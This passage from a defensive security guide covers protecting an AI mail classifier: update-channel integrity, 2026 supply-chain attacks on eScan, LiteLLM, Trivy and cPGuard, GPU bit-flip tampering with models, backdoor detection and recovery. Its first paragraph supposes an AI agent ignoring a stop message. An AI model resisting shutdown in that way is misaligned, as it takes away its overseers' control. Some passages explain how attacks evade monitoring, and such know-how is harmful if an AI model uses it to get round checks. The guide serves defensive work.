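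The firm also needs a way to stop the agent immediately. NSA recommends being able to block suspicious users at once and cut off incoming connections in a major incident. The emergency switch should revoke the agent's credentials, because the agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. Alerts that the agent leaves unfinished, or fails to process in normal operation, should stay open for an analyst. At 200 reports a day, the firm would need almost seven hours of an analyst's time for each day without the agent.

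## Running the update channel

Even if the example firm locks down every setting on its own server, its vendor can still send it a new threshold, model or program overnight. The firm can't close this update channel, because a filter that never changes misses more each month. But it can find out how the vendor protects the channel and decide how quickly each kind of update takes effect.

### From the build to the installed tool

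An update to the firm's mail classifier goes through six steps:

1. An engineer changes the code, a rule or the training data, and a build system turns the change into files.
2. The vendor tests the files.
3. A release program signs them.
4. The program uploads them to the vendor's storage. An open-source project uploads them to a public registry such as PyPI.
5. Distribution servers, often one group per region, copy the files.
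6. The installed tool asks a distribution server for anything new, downloads it, checks it and installs it, usually with high privileges.

In 2026 attackers broke into a regional distribution server in eScan's update channel and into the storage used by the update channel of cPGuard, a security suite for web hosting servers. In March of that year, attackers reached LiteLLM's users by stealing the token for uploading to PyPI. None of these attacks required changing the product's source code.

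If the installed tool checks a release's signature, it can detect changes made to the release in storage or on a distribution server. But old releases keep their valid signatures, so an attacker who controls a server can offer an old version with known flaws (a rollback attack). The attacker can also keep telling the tool that there is no newer release (a freeze attack).

### The Update Framework

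The Update Framework (TUF), a published design for update systems, addresses both attacks. It grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010) by Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine, who assumed that a vendor would eventually lose a key. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the public keys that its own checks depend on.

TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

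| Role | What it signs | Where the vendor should keep the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, divided among several people |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of every file customers may install | Offline, or on a machine used only for releases |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Online |
| Timestamp | The current version of the snapshot, with an expiry date soon afterwards | Online |

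The tool ships with a copy of the root list. To check for updates, it downloads the timestamp, which identifies the current snapshot, then the snapshot, the targets list and finally the files. It checks the signatures at each stage and compares each file's hash and size with those in the targets list.

To prevent rollback, the tool remembers the highest version number it has accepted for each list. To prevent freezing, it rejects any list that has expired. If a list has version $v$ and expiry time $e$, and the tool last accepted version $v_{\text{last}}$, then at time $t$ it accepts the list only when

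$$v \ge v_{\text{last}} \quad \text{and} \quad t < e.$$

Suppose the firm's tool has accepted version 41 of the vendor's list, and an attacker takes over the distribution server. The tool will refuse version 38 even though its signature is genuine, but if the attacker keeps offering version 41, the tool will accept it until the timestamp expires. If timestamps are valid for 24 hours, the attacker can hide new updates for at most a day before the tool reports an error. The firm has to send that error to someone who will read it. The computer's clock also has to be right, because an attacker who can turn it back can make the tool keep accepting an old timestamp.

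Dividing the keys limits what a thief can do with one. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because a program uses it every few hours, so it has to be online. Whoever has it can freeze customers at their current version but can't add a file, which requires the keys for the targets list and for both online roles. The vendor can require several signatures for the most important lists, for example from three of five root keys, so that an attacker who steals two still can't sign them. If the vendor loses a lesser key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root list without it, and installed tools switch over automatically.

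A vendor can still withdraw a bad release under these rules by publishing a new targets list, version 42, that refers to the old file.

TUF doesn't help if the vendor's own process signs something malicious, as LiteLLM's did in October 2026. It also adds little if one automated account can both upload a file and have it signed, because anyone who steals that account's credentials can then upload a malicious file and have it signed.

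### Updates that the installed tool should have rejected

Dividing the keys does not help if the installed tool checks signatures badly. Tomer Bar and Omer Attias of the security company SafeBreach demonstrated this with Microsoft Defender at the Black Hat conference in August 2023. From an ordinary user account, they got Defender to accept detection files that they had altered. They could remove known threats from the files, put malware on a list of harmless programs, or make Defender delete legitimate files. Microsoft had fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-24934, that April. Defender uses machine learning, but the researchers changed only its detection signatures and lists, not its models.

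Attackers did something similar in January 2026 to customers of eScan, an antivirus product made by the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. On 20 January they gained access to one of eScan's regional update servers and replaced a component of the product with malware. According to The Hacker News (2026), customers who updated from that regional group of servers received the malware over about two hours.

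According to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026), the malware tried to exclude the main Windows and program folders from scanning, changed settings for the detection databases and blocked further updates. It also wrote the current date into eScan's update record, so the product's window made it look up to date when no updates were arriving. On Kaspersky's test computer, eScan's self-protection stopped one of the changes, but updates still failed. Because the malware had blocked updates, some customers had to install the fix by hand.

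Reports conflict on whether the malicious file had a valid signature. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports a claim by Morphisec, the security company that made the attack public, that the attackers signed the file with a compromised eScan certificate. Kaspersky calls the signature fake and invalid. *eScan confirms update server breached to push malicious update*, a BleepingComputer news report that andytan (2026) copied to a forum, helps reconcile these accounts. The file had what appeared to be eScan's certificate, but Windows and the scanning service VirusTotal both flagged the signature as invalid.

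The signature was therefore probably invalid. Anyone with the file can repeat the check. Copying a certificate from a genuine program onto another file would produce this result. In that case, the attackers never had eScan's private key, and a strict signature check on customers' computers would have stopped the update.

The number of victims is also in dispute. Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that Morphisec saw the attack on all of its customers who used eScan, while MicroWorld said it affected a small subset of its own customers. Kaspersky found hundreds of targeted machines, mostly in South Asia, which fits an attack through a regional server. But it could count only machines that sent it data, so the real number was presumably higher. MicroWorld told SecurityWeek that it had found no evidence of further malware or stolen data (*eScan Antivirus Delivers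 Malware in Supply Chain Attack*).

None of these reports mentions a detection model, so it is unclear whether eScan uses one. If it does, the attackers did not need to alter it, because a model cannot classify a file that the product is set to skip.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a security tool made by Aqua Security. Trivy checks software for known flaws using databases and rules rather than a trained model. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP altered Trivy and the GitHub component that runs it in build pipelines. The group still had access from an earlier break-in because Aqua had not replaced all its credentials at once.

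USX Cyber's *Guardient Newsletter April 2026* (2026) reports that the group redirected 76 of the component's 77 version tags to malicious code. Developers who requested a version they had used for months would therefore have received malicious code under the same tag. The scans appeared to finish normally while the malware collected passwords and keys. On 23 March the group attacked tools from another security company, Checkmarx, in the same way, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

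LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies two further causes: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The altered scanner could therefore read a token for uploading to PyPI, which a scanner does not need.

On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both stole credentials. The first ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, but the second ran whenever Python started, including during installation.

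Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) explains that a hash check would have passed, because the attackers had published through the real account and the hashes matched their files. Checking the source repository would have been more useful, because it had no release numbered 1.82.7 or 1.82.8.

The attack was discovered because of a mistake in the malware. Each Python process it started launched another, until about 11,000 of them froze the laptop of Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch. A plug-in in his code editor depended on LiteLLM and had downloaded the newest version without him choosing to install it. When other users began discussing the problem on GitHub, the attackers posted 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in under two minutes and used a maintainer's account to close the discussion.

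Accounts of how long the malicious versions were available range from 40 minutes to three hours:

| Source | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes, until 11:25 UTC |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | About 3 hours, until roughly 13:38 UTC |

The two shortest figures can't be right. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records that McMahon downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 to confirm his finding, 33 minutes after the supposed quarantine. The 46-minute figure comes from FutureSearch's own later article, *LiteLLM Hack*.

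The best figure for the time from upload to quarantine is 2 hours 32 minutes, from PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The upload was at 10:39, so the quarantine was at about 13:11. PyPI also says the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, the same minute McMahon wrote to its security team. Snyk gives an approximate quarantine time less than half an hour after PyPI's.

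FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in all, so a firm that searched its old logs for only those 46 minutes could miss a later affected install. Both counts include automated downloads. LiteLLM tells users to check everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which is safer.

Whether users received the malware depended on whether they had pinned their dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements that would have allowed a malicious version, so a firm can be exposed through a product whose label doesn't mention LiteLLM. NCSC Ireland's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack* recommends pinning by hash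 where possible.

The attackers altered the software around LiteLLM's filters and no detection model. The gateway itself is ordinary software.

### guardrails-ai and cPGuard

Of these cases, the malicious version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai is the closest to an attack on an AI security tool, since some of the library's filters use trained models. It was part of the May campaign that also hit TanStack. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail* (2026), the attacker published the version at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, and researchers identified it within about two hours. PyPI then quarantined the project, but the record doesn't give the time of the quarantine.

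The record does not describe any change to a model or to a filter's verdicts. Its advice is to replace every credential the affected machine could reach. The maintainers found no sign that the malicious version had contacted their servers, but this is only slightly reassuring because a thief would normally send stolen data somewhere else.

A firm that relied on vulnerability databases would have learned of the attack too late. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) is dated 19 May, eight days after the attack, and the NVD published its entry on 5 June.

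cPGuard's customers had even less warning. Between 02:04 and 02:09 UTC on 2 November 2026, an attacker uploaded eight fake versions to the storage from which the product fetches its updates. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that about 2,950 servers installed them over the next 70 minutes or more and ran them with full administrator rights. The script copied password hashes, keys and command histories, and left a hidden way back in.

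The attacker had spent about ten hours preparing, partly by signing up for a free trial and studying how the product communicated with its maker, OPSShield. The script sent the stolen data to OPSShield's own licensing server, where the attacker could collect it. Allowing the product to contact only its vendor, normally a sensible restriction, would not have stopped the theft.

OPSShield doesn't yet know how the attacker obtained the key to its update storage. That key seems to have been enough to publish an update, which suggests that the installed product either didn't check a separate signature or accepted one the attacker could produce. With TUF, the attacker would also have needed to steal signing keys, the most important of which should have been offline.

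It is unclear whether cPGuard uses AI. OPSSHIELD's release notes describe web firewall rules and a module with adjustable thresholds that watches logs for password guessing. Neither requires a trained model, and Zorz's report mentions no change to one.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

An update can do widespread damage even when no attacker is involved. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, its endpoint product. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

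The file contained new rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains that the rules were written for 21 input values but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last position, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed. Because part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's tool for checking such files before release was also written as if 21 values would be supplied, so it approved the file.

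CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again on every restart, before they could download the correction.

The update didn't change Falcon's machine learning models. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Those precautions didn't apply to rule files, which went to everyone at once, so customers who had chosen an older version received the faulty rules at the same time as everyone else. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing rule files in stages and given customers some control over when they arrive.

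### Testing a 24-hour hold

A firm that waited a day before installing updates would have avoided most of these problems. The table shows whether a 24-hour hold would have stopped the malicious releases of 2026, assuming the product lets customers set one.

| Malicious release | Available for | Would a 24-hour hold have avoided it? | Does the product use a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eScan, 20 January | About 2 hours | Yes | Unclear |
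| Trivy's altered version tags, 19 March | Unclear | Not reliably | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Not in the gateway itself |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1, 11 May | About 2 hours until researchers identified it | Almost certainly | In some filters |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, 21 October | About 1 hour 45 minutes (package), just over 2 hours 30 minutes (images) | Yes | Not in the gateway itself |
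| cPGuard, 2 November | At least 70 minutes | Probably | Unclear |

The firm should count the hold from when a file with that exact hash first appeared, and restart it if the content changes. The tag's age is unreliable because an attacker can move an old tag to new code, as happened with Trivy.

Attacks on other popular software were similarly short. PyPI quarantined malicious versions of the telnyx package after 3 hours 42 minutes, and Google Cloud reports that malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, were removed within three hours. A six-hour hold would have covered all the known times, so a full day may look excessive.

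But somebody noticed these attacks quickly. Borecraft (2026) describes malware in a series of releases of DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program. Customers had been downloading it from the maker's own site, with a valid signature, since 8 April 2026. Kaspersky compared the time it went undetected to that of the 2023 attack on 3CX's telephone software. A 24-hour hold would almost certainly have ended before anyone detected the malware. PyPI's example of a hold lasts three days, but no fixed period covers an attack that stays hidden for weeks.

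### What the hold costs

Suppose criminals start sending the example firm 100 fraudulent messages a day that its classifier can recognise only with the newest update. If the firm installs the update immediately, the classifier blocks them. Waiting 24 hours would let up to 100 through, on top of the 50 malicious messages the firm misses on a normal day, and waiting six hours would let up to 25 through.

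If this happened with 50 updates a year, the 24-hour hold would add as many as 5,000 malicious messages to the roughly 18,000 the firm misses anyway. That is a large increase to accept for protection against an event that may never happen to this vendor.

The firm can compare the two risks roughly. Let $p$ be the chance that an update is malicious, $s$ the chance that someone exposes it during the hold, and $m$ the number of extra malicious messages that reach employees because of the hold. If $L$ is the harm of installing a malicious update, measured in the same unit of delivered malicious messages, holding is worthwhile when

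$$p \, s \, L > m.$$

Assume that one update in 1,000 is malicious and someone exposes it in time in 90% of cases. Holding an update that would have stopped 100 messages is then worthwhile only if a malicious update does more harm than about 111,000 delivered messages, or six years of the classifier's ordinary misses. For an update that changes the administrators' console and would stop perhaps one message, the threshold is about 1,100 messages, or 22 days of ordinary misses. The assumed rate is probably too high for most vendors, and a lower rate would make holding harder to justify. Even so, the comparison shows that the firm shouldn't apply the same delay to every update.

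The value of $s$ depends entirely on other people. LiteLLM's users benefited from a bug in the malware that froze a laptop, and from 13 people who reported the package to PyPI. If every customer had waited 24 hours, no laptop would have frozen on the first day. When a product has its own private update channel, the first victims may be the only people able to notice a malicious update. eScan's customers were lucky that some of them also ran Morphisec's product, which detected the malicious update.

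Holding a fix for a known flaw is also dangerous, since attackers can study the fix and attack those who haven't installed it. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two common programs for updating dependencies, skip the hold for security updates by default. The firm can do the same for a flaw that affects it, after an engineer has confirmed through a second source that the update is genuine.

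During the hold, the tool should still download the vendor's signed lists and check their version numbers and expiry dates. Otherwise the firm could not tell its own delay from a freeze attack.

### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. It might start with its own computers, then go to 1% of customers, 10% and finally everyone, with a pause at each stage. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. That would still have been a serious incident, but the company would have had a chance to stop before reaching the other 8.4 million.

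The pause has to be long enough for problems to appear, and somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a problem. Crashes and computers that stop reporting after an update are both easy to count. The vendor should halt the update automatically if either occurs, because a person who has to be woken up may take an hour to decide.

Staging is less effective against an attacker. Malware that copies passwords causes no crashes, and eScan's malware faked the date of the last update. An attacker could design an update to do nothing for a week. Stages still limit how many customers receive a malicious update before an outsider notices it, but only if the attacker can't skip them. OPSShield's attacker reached thousands of servers in little more than an hour after writing to one storage location. A vendor should therefore assign each installed copy to a stage and have that copy refuse updates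 until its turn, without letting the distribution server override the delay.

The firm can also stage updates itself. It could run a second copy of the mail classifier, install each update there first, and send that copy 1% of incoming mail, or 10,000 messages a day. The classifier normally blocks about 10 harmless messages in a sample of that size. If a faulty update raised that number to about 100, an administrator would see the change within hours.

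A drop in detection is much harder to see this way. The sample contains only about 10 malicious messages a day, so if the detection rate fell from 95% to 70%, the tool would catch seven instead of nine or ten, which could easily happen by chance. Running the tool on the reference set from the acceptance test, which has 3,000 malicious messages, is a far better check and takes minutes.

The second copy should hold no real passwords or keys, because a malicious update can steal them before any test starts. LiteLLM 1.82.8 began stealing credentials during installation. The copy should also be unable to reach the firm's other servers, and it should receive only copies of mail that the main classifier is screening as usual, so that a bad update can't deliver or lose any real mail.

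### Separate speeds for rules, models and code

Rules, models and program code differ in what a bad update can do and in how much a delay costs. The firm could set these speeds for its mail classifier:

| Kind of update | What a bad one can do | Cost of delay | The firm's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and lists of known threats | Let through or block a whole class of mail, or crash the tool | High within hours | Reference set, one hour on the second copy, then everywhere |
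| Models | Misjudge some messages, or respond to a hidden trigger | Moderate over days | Reference set, one day on the second copy, then everywhere |
| Program code | Do anything the tool's account can do, including stealing mail and keys | Low, unless it fixes a flaw | Three-day hold, checks of source and signer, then the second copy |
| Update address and signing keys | Make the tool accept an attacker's updates | Almost none | Two people confirm the change with the vendor by telephone |

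With a one-hour delay for rules, about four of the campaign's 100 daily messages would get through instead of all 100. An hour is too short for outsiders to find most malicious updates, so this schedule is safe only if a rule file can't do what a program can. The firm should ask the vendor whether its rules contain executable code and whether a malformed rule can crash the tool. It should ask the same about models. A model in pickle format can run code, so it belongs on the slower schedule for programs.

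Updates released at different speeds also need separate signing keys. If one key signs everything, an attacker who steals it can send a malicious program through the fast route for rules. TUF lets the holder of the targets keys delegate to another key the right to sign only certain files. The vendor could keep the key for rules on a server that uses it several times a day, and require two offline keys for programs. Someone who stole the rules key could still weaken the filter by removing rules, but the installed tool would refuse a program signed with that key.

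Some vendors put several kinds of change in one package, so the firm can't delay the new program without also delaying the new rules. For a mail filter with a second layer of protection behind it, delaying both by a few hours may be a reasonable compromise. Before buying, the firm should ask whether the product separates program updates from rule updates.

A customer should also test whether the settings that delay updates work. An engineer can set one computer to stay a version behind, wait a week and compare the dates of its program, models and rules with the vendor's release notes. If the program is a week old but the rules arrived that morning, the delay covers only the program, as it did for CrowdStrike's customers in 2024.

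## Detecting tampering in operation and recovering from it

The safeguards so far control what gets into the example firm's mail classifier. The firm also has to find out whether someone has changed the tool since it went into service. It runs six checks, and none of them is enough by itself:

| Check | How often | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the tool's files | At each load, then hourly | Altered weights, tokenizer, labels or program | Changes in memory, and files that were already bad when the firm recorded their hashes |
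| Attestation of the machine | At each start | An unexpected operating system, driver or server program | Anything that changes after the start |
| Settings compared with an approved copy | Hourly | A changed threshold, action, allow-list or update address | Changes that someone reverses between two checks, and exemptions built into the product |
| Reference set | Daily | Changed verdicts on ordinary messages, whatever the cause | Hidden triggers |
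| Independent second detector | On every message | Attacks that only the main classifier passes | Attacks that both tools pass |
| Logs stored on another machine | Continuously | Deleted records, or a tool that has gone silent | False entries that the altered tool writes itself |

As with the firm's old weekly hash check, a separate machine should hold the expected values and make the comparisons.

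NSA recommends continuously scanning models and their host machines for tampering. Hourly hashes come close to that and cut the longest delay in detecting tampering from seven days, under the firm's old weekly check, to one hour. When loading a model, the server should read the file once, then hash and load those same bytes. If it reads the file again to load it, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads.

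Attestation of the machine uses a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). As the computer starts, each program computes the hash $h$ of the next one before running it, and the chip adds that hash to a running record:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA256}(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h).$$

The chip offers no way to set $r$ to a chosen value, so a malicious driver can't erase its own entry after it loads. The chip signs the record with a key that never leaves it, and the other machine compares the record with the expected value. Legitimate updates also change the record, so if the firm doesn't add the new value to its list of expected values at each update, administrators will get used to dismissing the alarm.

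When the monitoring program compares settings, it should read the values in use from the running server, because the settings file may have changed since the server loaded it. If an attacker raises the threshold for ten minutes, an hourly check made at a random time has only a one in six chance of catching the change. An attacker who knows when the checks run can avoid them entirely. The server should therefore also send the log machine a record of every change as it happens.

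Logs are most useful when the firm can compare them with another system's count. If the mail server passed 1,000,000 messages to the classifier and the log contains 999,400 verdicts, the model did not classify 600 messages. The tool's own status reports are much weaker evidence, as the eScan and Trivy attacks showed.

### Changes in memory

The hash check examines the file on disk, but the server scores messages with a copy of the weights in memory, often on a graphics processor (GPU). Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, damaged models in GPU memory without changing their files. They used Rowhammer, an effect in which rapidly accessing some rows of memory flips bits in a nearby row.

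On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a common workstation GPU, they found eight bits they could flip. The harm depended on where in a weight the flip landed. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign $s$, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $m$, and its value is normally

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

Changing the highest bit of $e$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. One such flip cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to less than 0.1%. Two other flips changed bits in the fraction and had almost no effect on any of the five models tested.

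This attack is crude because the researchers couldn't choose which weight they hit. They reported the worst result of 50 attempts for each model, although about eight were usually enough. A mail classifier damaged this way would probably give nearly every message the same verdict, which running the reference set would show immediately.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained much finer control. They used bit flips to alter the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory a program may use, and could then read and write all of it. By changing one instruction in a mathematical library that the models relied on, they reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights remained intact even in memory, so hashing the loaded weights would not have detected the change. An attacker with this access could presumably make a subtler change, such as adding a backdoor, though the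 researchers didn't demonstrate one. They also took over the whole computer, including the programs that would check for tampering.

Both attacks assumed that the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC corrects one wrong bit in a small group of bits and detects two. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated it. With ECC off, the researchers produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the first attack. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same group. With ECC on, double errors crashed the GPU about once an hour, and a triple error went undetected and gave the researchers control of the computer. They needed about four days to find suitable bits and less than two minutes to use them.

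Those four days give a defender some chance to notice. Lin and colleagues suggest watching for a jump in the number of errors the GPU corrects or of memory rows it replaces. Neither count is fully reliable, because the GPU doesn't replace a row after an undetected error, and its count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand. The firm should therefore investigate an early rise rather than wait for a large one.

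A vulnerability scanner may not report GPUThor because it has no CVE number, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that provides computing for research. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the exploit code's publication date.

All three attacks are research demonstrations that start with a program the attacker can already run on the GPU, so the example firm's best defence is to let nobody else use the classifier's GPU. The risk is harder to judge in a shared cloud. *GPUHammer* says that two NVIDIA features, one that partitions a GPU and one that reserves it for a single protected virtual machine, should stop its attack between customers, but *GPUBreach* lists the effect of both on its own attack as unknown.

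ECC is still worth turning on, since it stops the two earlier attacks. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. GPUThor found no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 models it tested, or on GPUs with HBM or GDDR6X memory, and the firm can consider this when it next buys hardware.

Besides using Rowhammer, an intruder with administrator rights can change a running model by editing the server's memory directly. The daily reference set can detect either kind of change only if its messages go to the process that is screening real mail, because a new copy of the model started for the test would load its weights from the undamaged file. A firm with several servers has to test each one. Restarting a server after it passes the test clears any small change that the test missed, at least until the attacker makes it again.

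### Alarms based on daily counts

The simplest sign of trouble is a fall in the number of malicious messages the tool blocks. The example firm's classifier normally catches 950 a day. If malicious messages arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{950} \approx 31$. An alarm set three standard deviations below normal goes off when the count falls by roughly 92, to about 858. It would go off by chance about once every two years.

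A fall of 92 means the detection rate has dropped from 95% to about 86%. Even then, the alarm would sound on only about half the days, because random variation would keep the count above the threshold on the others. The figure of 92 also applies only if the firm knows which blocked messages were malicious. If it counts all 1,949 blocked messages instead, the count has to fall by about 132 to reach the threshold.

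Averaging over several days makes the alarm more sensitive. Over $n$ days, the average daily fall that triggers it is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{950}{n}}.$$

For 30 days, this is about 17 messages a day, or just over 500 in total. An attacker who weakened the filter so that it passed ten more a day would deliver 300 extra messages and would probably not trigger the alarm.

Real attacks are less regular than this. One criminal may send 400 nearly identical messages on Tuesday and none on Wednesday. If the standard deviation is 150 instead of 31, the one-day alarm goes off only when catches fall by 450, almost half the total. The 30-day alarm goes off when catches fall by an average of about 82 a day, if the days are independent. Usually they aren't, because a campaign can last for weeks, so averaging helps less than the formula suggests.

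The reference set avoids this problem because it contains the same messages every day. If tampering lowers the detection rate from 95% to 94%, the live count falls by about ten, too few to notice. In the reference set, about 30 of the verdicts on the 3,000 malicious messages would change, whereas none should change if the tool is unaltered.

Backdoors are harder to find because the attacker's messages usually arrive in addition to the normal mail. The classifier still blocks its usual 950 messages, and the 20 that carry the trigger are counted among almost a million delivered ones. The second detector can help here. Suppose the firm's invoice classifier flags 130 messages a day that the main one has passed, of which 30 are malicious and 100 are false alarms. If it also flags 12 of the 20 messages with the trigger, the total rises to 142. The daily total normally has a standard deviation of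 about 11, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would need about nine days of data. An analyst who read the flagged messages might notice sooner that 12 of them looked alike.

If the attacker sends only one message, no count will reveal it. The second detector may happen to flag it, or the accounts department may call the supplier before paying the false invoice.

### The first hours after an alarm

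Suppose the morning's reference run shows changed scores on 40 messages, and an engineer confirms that the weights in memory differ from the file. The firm needs another way to screen its mail before it switches off the classifier, because otherwise about 42 malicious messages an hour would get through. An archived version on a new machine is a better replacement than the test copy that receives each update early, since the same bad update may have altered the test copy. Until the archived version is ready, the invoice classifier can run alone while the firm holds messages with links or attachments. The team should arrange this by telephone, because an intruder in the mail filter may be reading the team's email.

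Next, the engineer cuts the altered server's network connections in both directions but leaves the power on, because shutting the server down would erase its memory, which in this case contains the only altered copy of the model.

She then copies the memory, disks and logs before anyone repairs anything. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which Docker quarantined two malicious Trivy images so that its staff could examine them.

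The same attack shows why copies matter. To disguise the altered versions of Trivy's GitHub component, the attacker gave each one the author, date and description of the original change. But as Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains, a change dated 2021 then appeared to build on one from March 2026. Deleting the bad versions without copying them first would have destroyed this proof of forgery. Because the intruder may still hold working keys, copying should take hours at most, and the analysis can wait.

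### Replacing every credential at once

Aqua Security had a chance to prevent the March attack on Trivy. In late February 2026, attackers used a misconfiguration in the project's automated workflows to steal a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials.

The company said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that the replacement "was not atomic", meaning that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The work took a few days, and the company said the attacker could have used a still-valid token during that time to steal the new ones.

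Suppose an intruder holds tokens A and B, either of which can read a project's stored secrets. On Monday the team revokes A and stores a new A, which the intruder reads with B. On Tuesday the team revokes B and stores a new B, which the intruder reads with the new A. The intruder now holds both replacement tokens.

Aqua said in its statement only that this could have happened, so the exact route remains uncertain. It later said more firmly that the replacement was incomplete and left the attacker with working credentials. On 19 March the attacker used them to publish the malicious versions of Trivy.

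Aqua Security thought it had contained the attack that evening. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. The company took this as confirmation that the attacker had regained access. It was already bringing in an outside incident response company when it noticed the new activity. By 24 March it was also replacing credentials across all its environments and moving away from long-lived tokens.

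The example firm should revoke every credential that the classifier's server could reach before issuing replacements. Its inventory should already list these credentials: the keys for the mail system, the vendor's submission endpoint, the log machine and the build pipeline, as well as administrators' passwords. The firm also has to close any open sessions, because changing a password doesn't always end them. It should then create the new credentials on a clean computer and keep them off the altered server. The tools that depend on the old keys will stop for perhaps an hour, which is another reason to have the substitute filter running before this step.

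If the firm's gateway holds a customer's key, the customer may be the only one who can revoke it, so the firm should call them before starting recovery. An intruder may need only one overlooked key, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

### When the tool refuses its own repair

eScan's customers had a different problem. Normally an antivirus vendor can repair a bad update by sending another one. The eScan malware prevented this by changing the HOSTS file, a list on each computer that overrides the normal way of finding a server's address. The product could no longer reach its update servers, so the correction couldn't reach the product.

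MicroWorld, the maker of eScan, isolated the affected servers, which stayed offline for more than eight hours, according to The Hacker News. It then prepared a patch that reversed the malicious changes, but customers had to contact the company to get it. Its 22 January notice described a "temporary update service disruption" caused by unauthorised access. SecurityWeek reports that the attack became widely known only a week later, when Morphisec published its findings. During that week, customers who looked at eScan's window would have seen the malware's false update date and had little reason to ask for a patch.

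Reversing the changes to eScan might not have been enough either. The malware could download further programs, but it first checked each computer and did not download them if it found certain analysis tools or other security products, including Kaspersky's. Two computers that received the same bad update could therefore need very different amounts of cleaning. According to Help Net Security, Morphisec advised users to assume that their computers were compromised and isolate them, then look for unexpected scheduled tasks, suspicious registry entries and blocked eScan addresses.

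The example firm can prepare for this by arranging a way to repair each security tool without using the tool's own update channel. For laptops, this could be the system the firm uses to install other software, or a USB drive with an installer whose hash the vendor has confirmed by telephone. The firm should test the repair method on a few computers each year. Repairing 500 laptops by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, or more than four weeks for one person.

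It should also record, on its own network, when each computer last downloaded an update. If a laptop's window shows today's date but the network has no record of a download for six days, someone should examine the laptop.

### Rebuilding the tool and rechecking its verdicts

The firm should rebuild the classifier's server from the operating system up, since nobody can be sure of finding everything an intruder left behind. NSA advises preparing automatic rollbacks to the last known good state. Deciding which state was good is difficult. A backup made yesterday may contain an extra allow-list entry added last week, so the settings should come from the approved copy. If the vendor shipped the alteration, the firm has to return to an earlier, unaltered release, which the vendor has to identify. An older model misses more new attacks, and an older program may have known flaws, so the firm should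 keep the server closed to outsiders and use the old release only until a corrected one arrives.

Before the rebuilt server receives real mail, the engineer repeats the source and signature checks, runs the reference set and the private set of labelled messages, and only then installs the new credentials.

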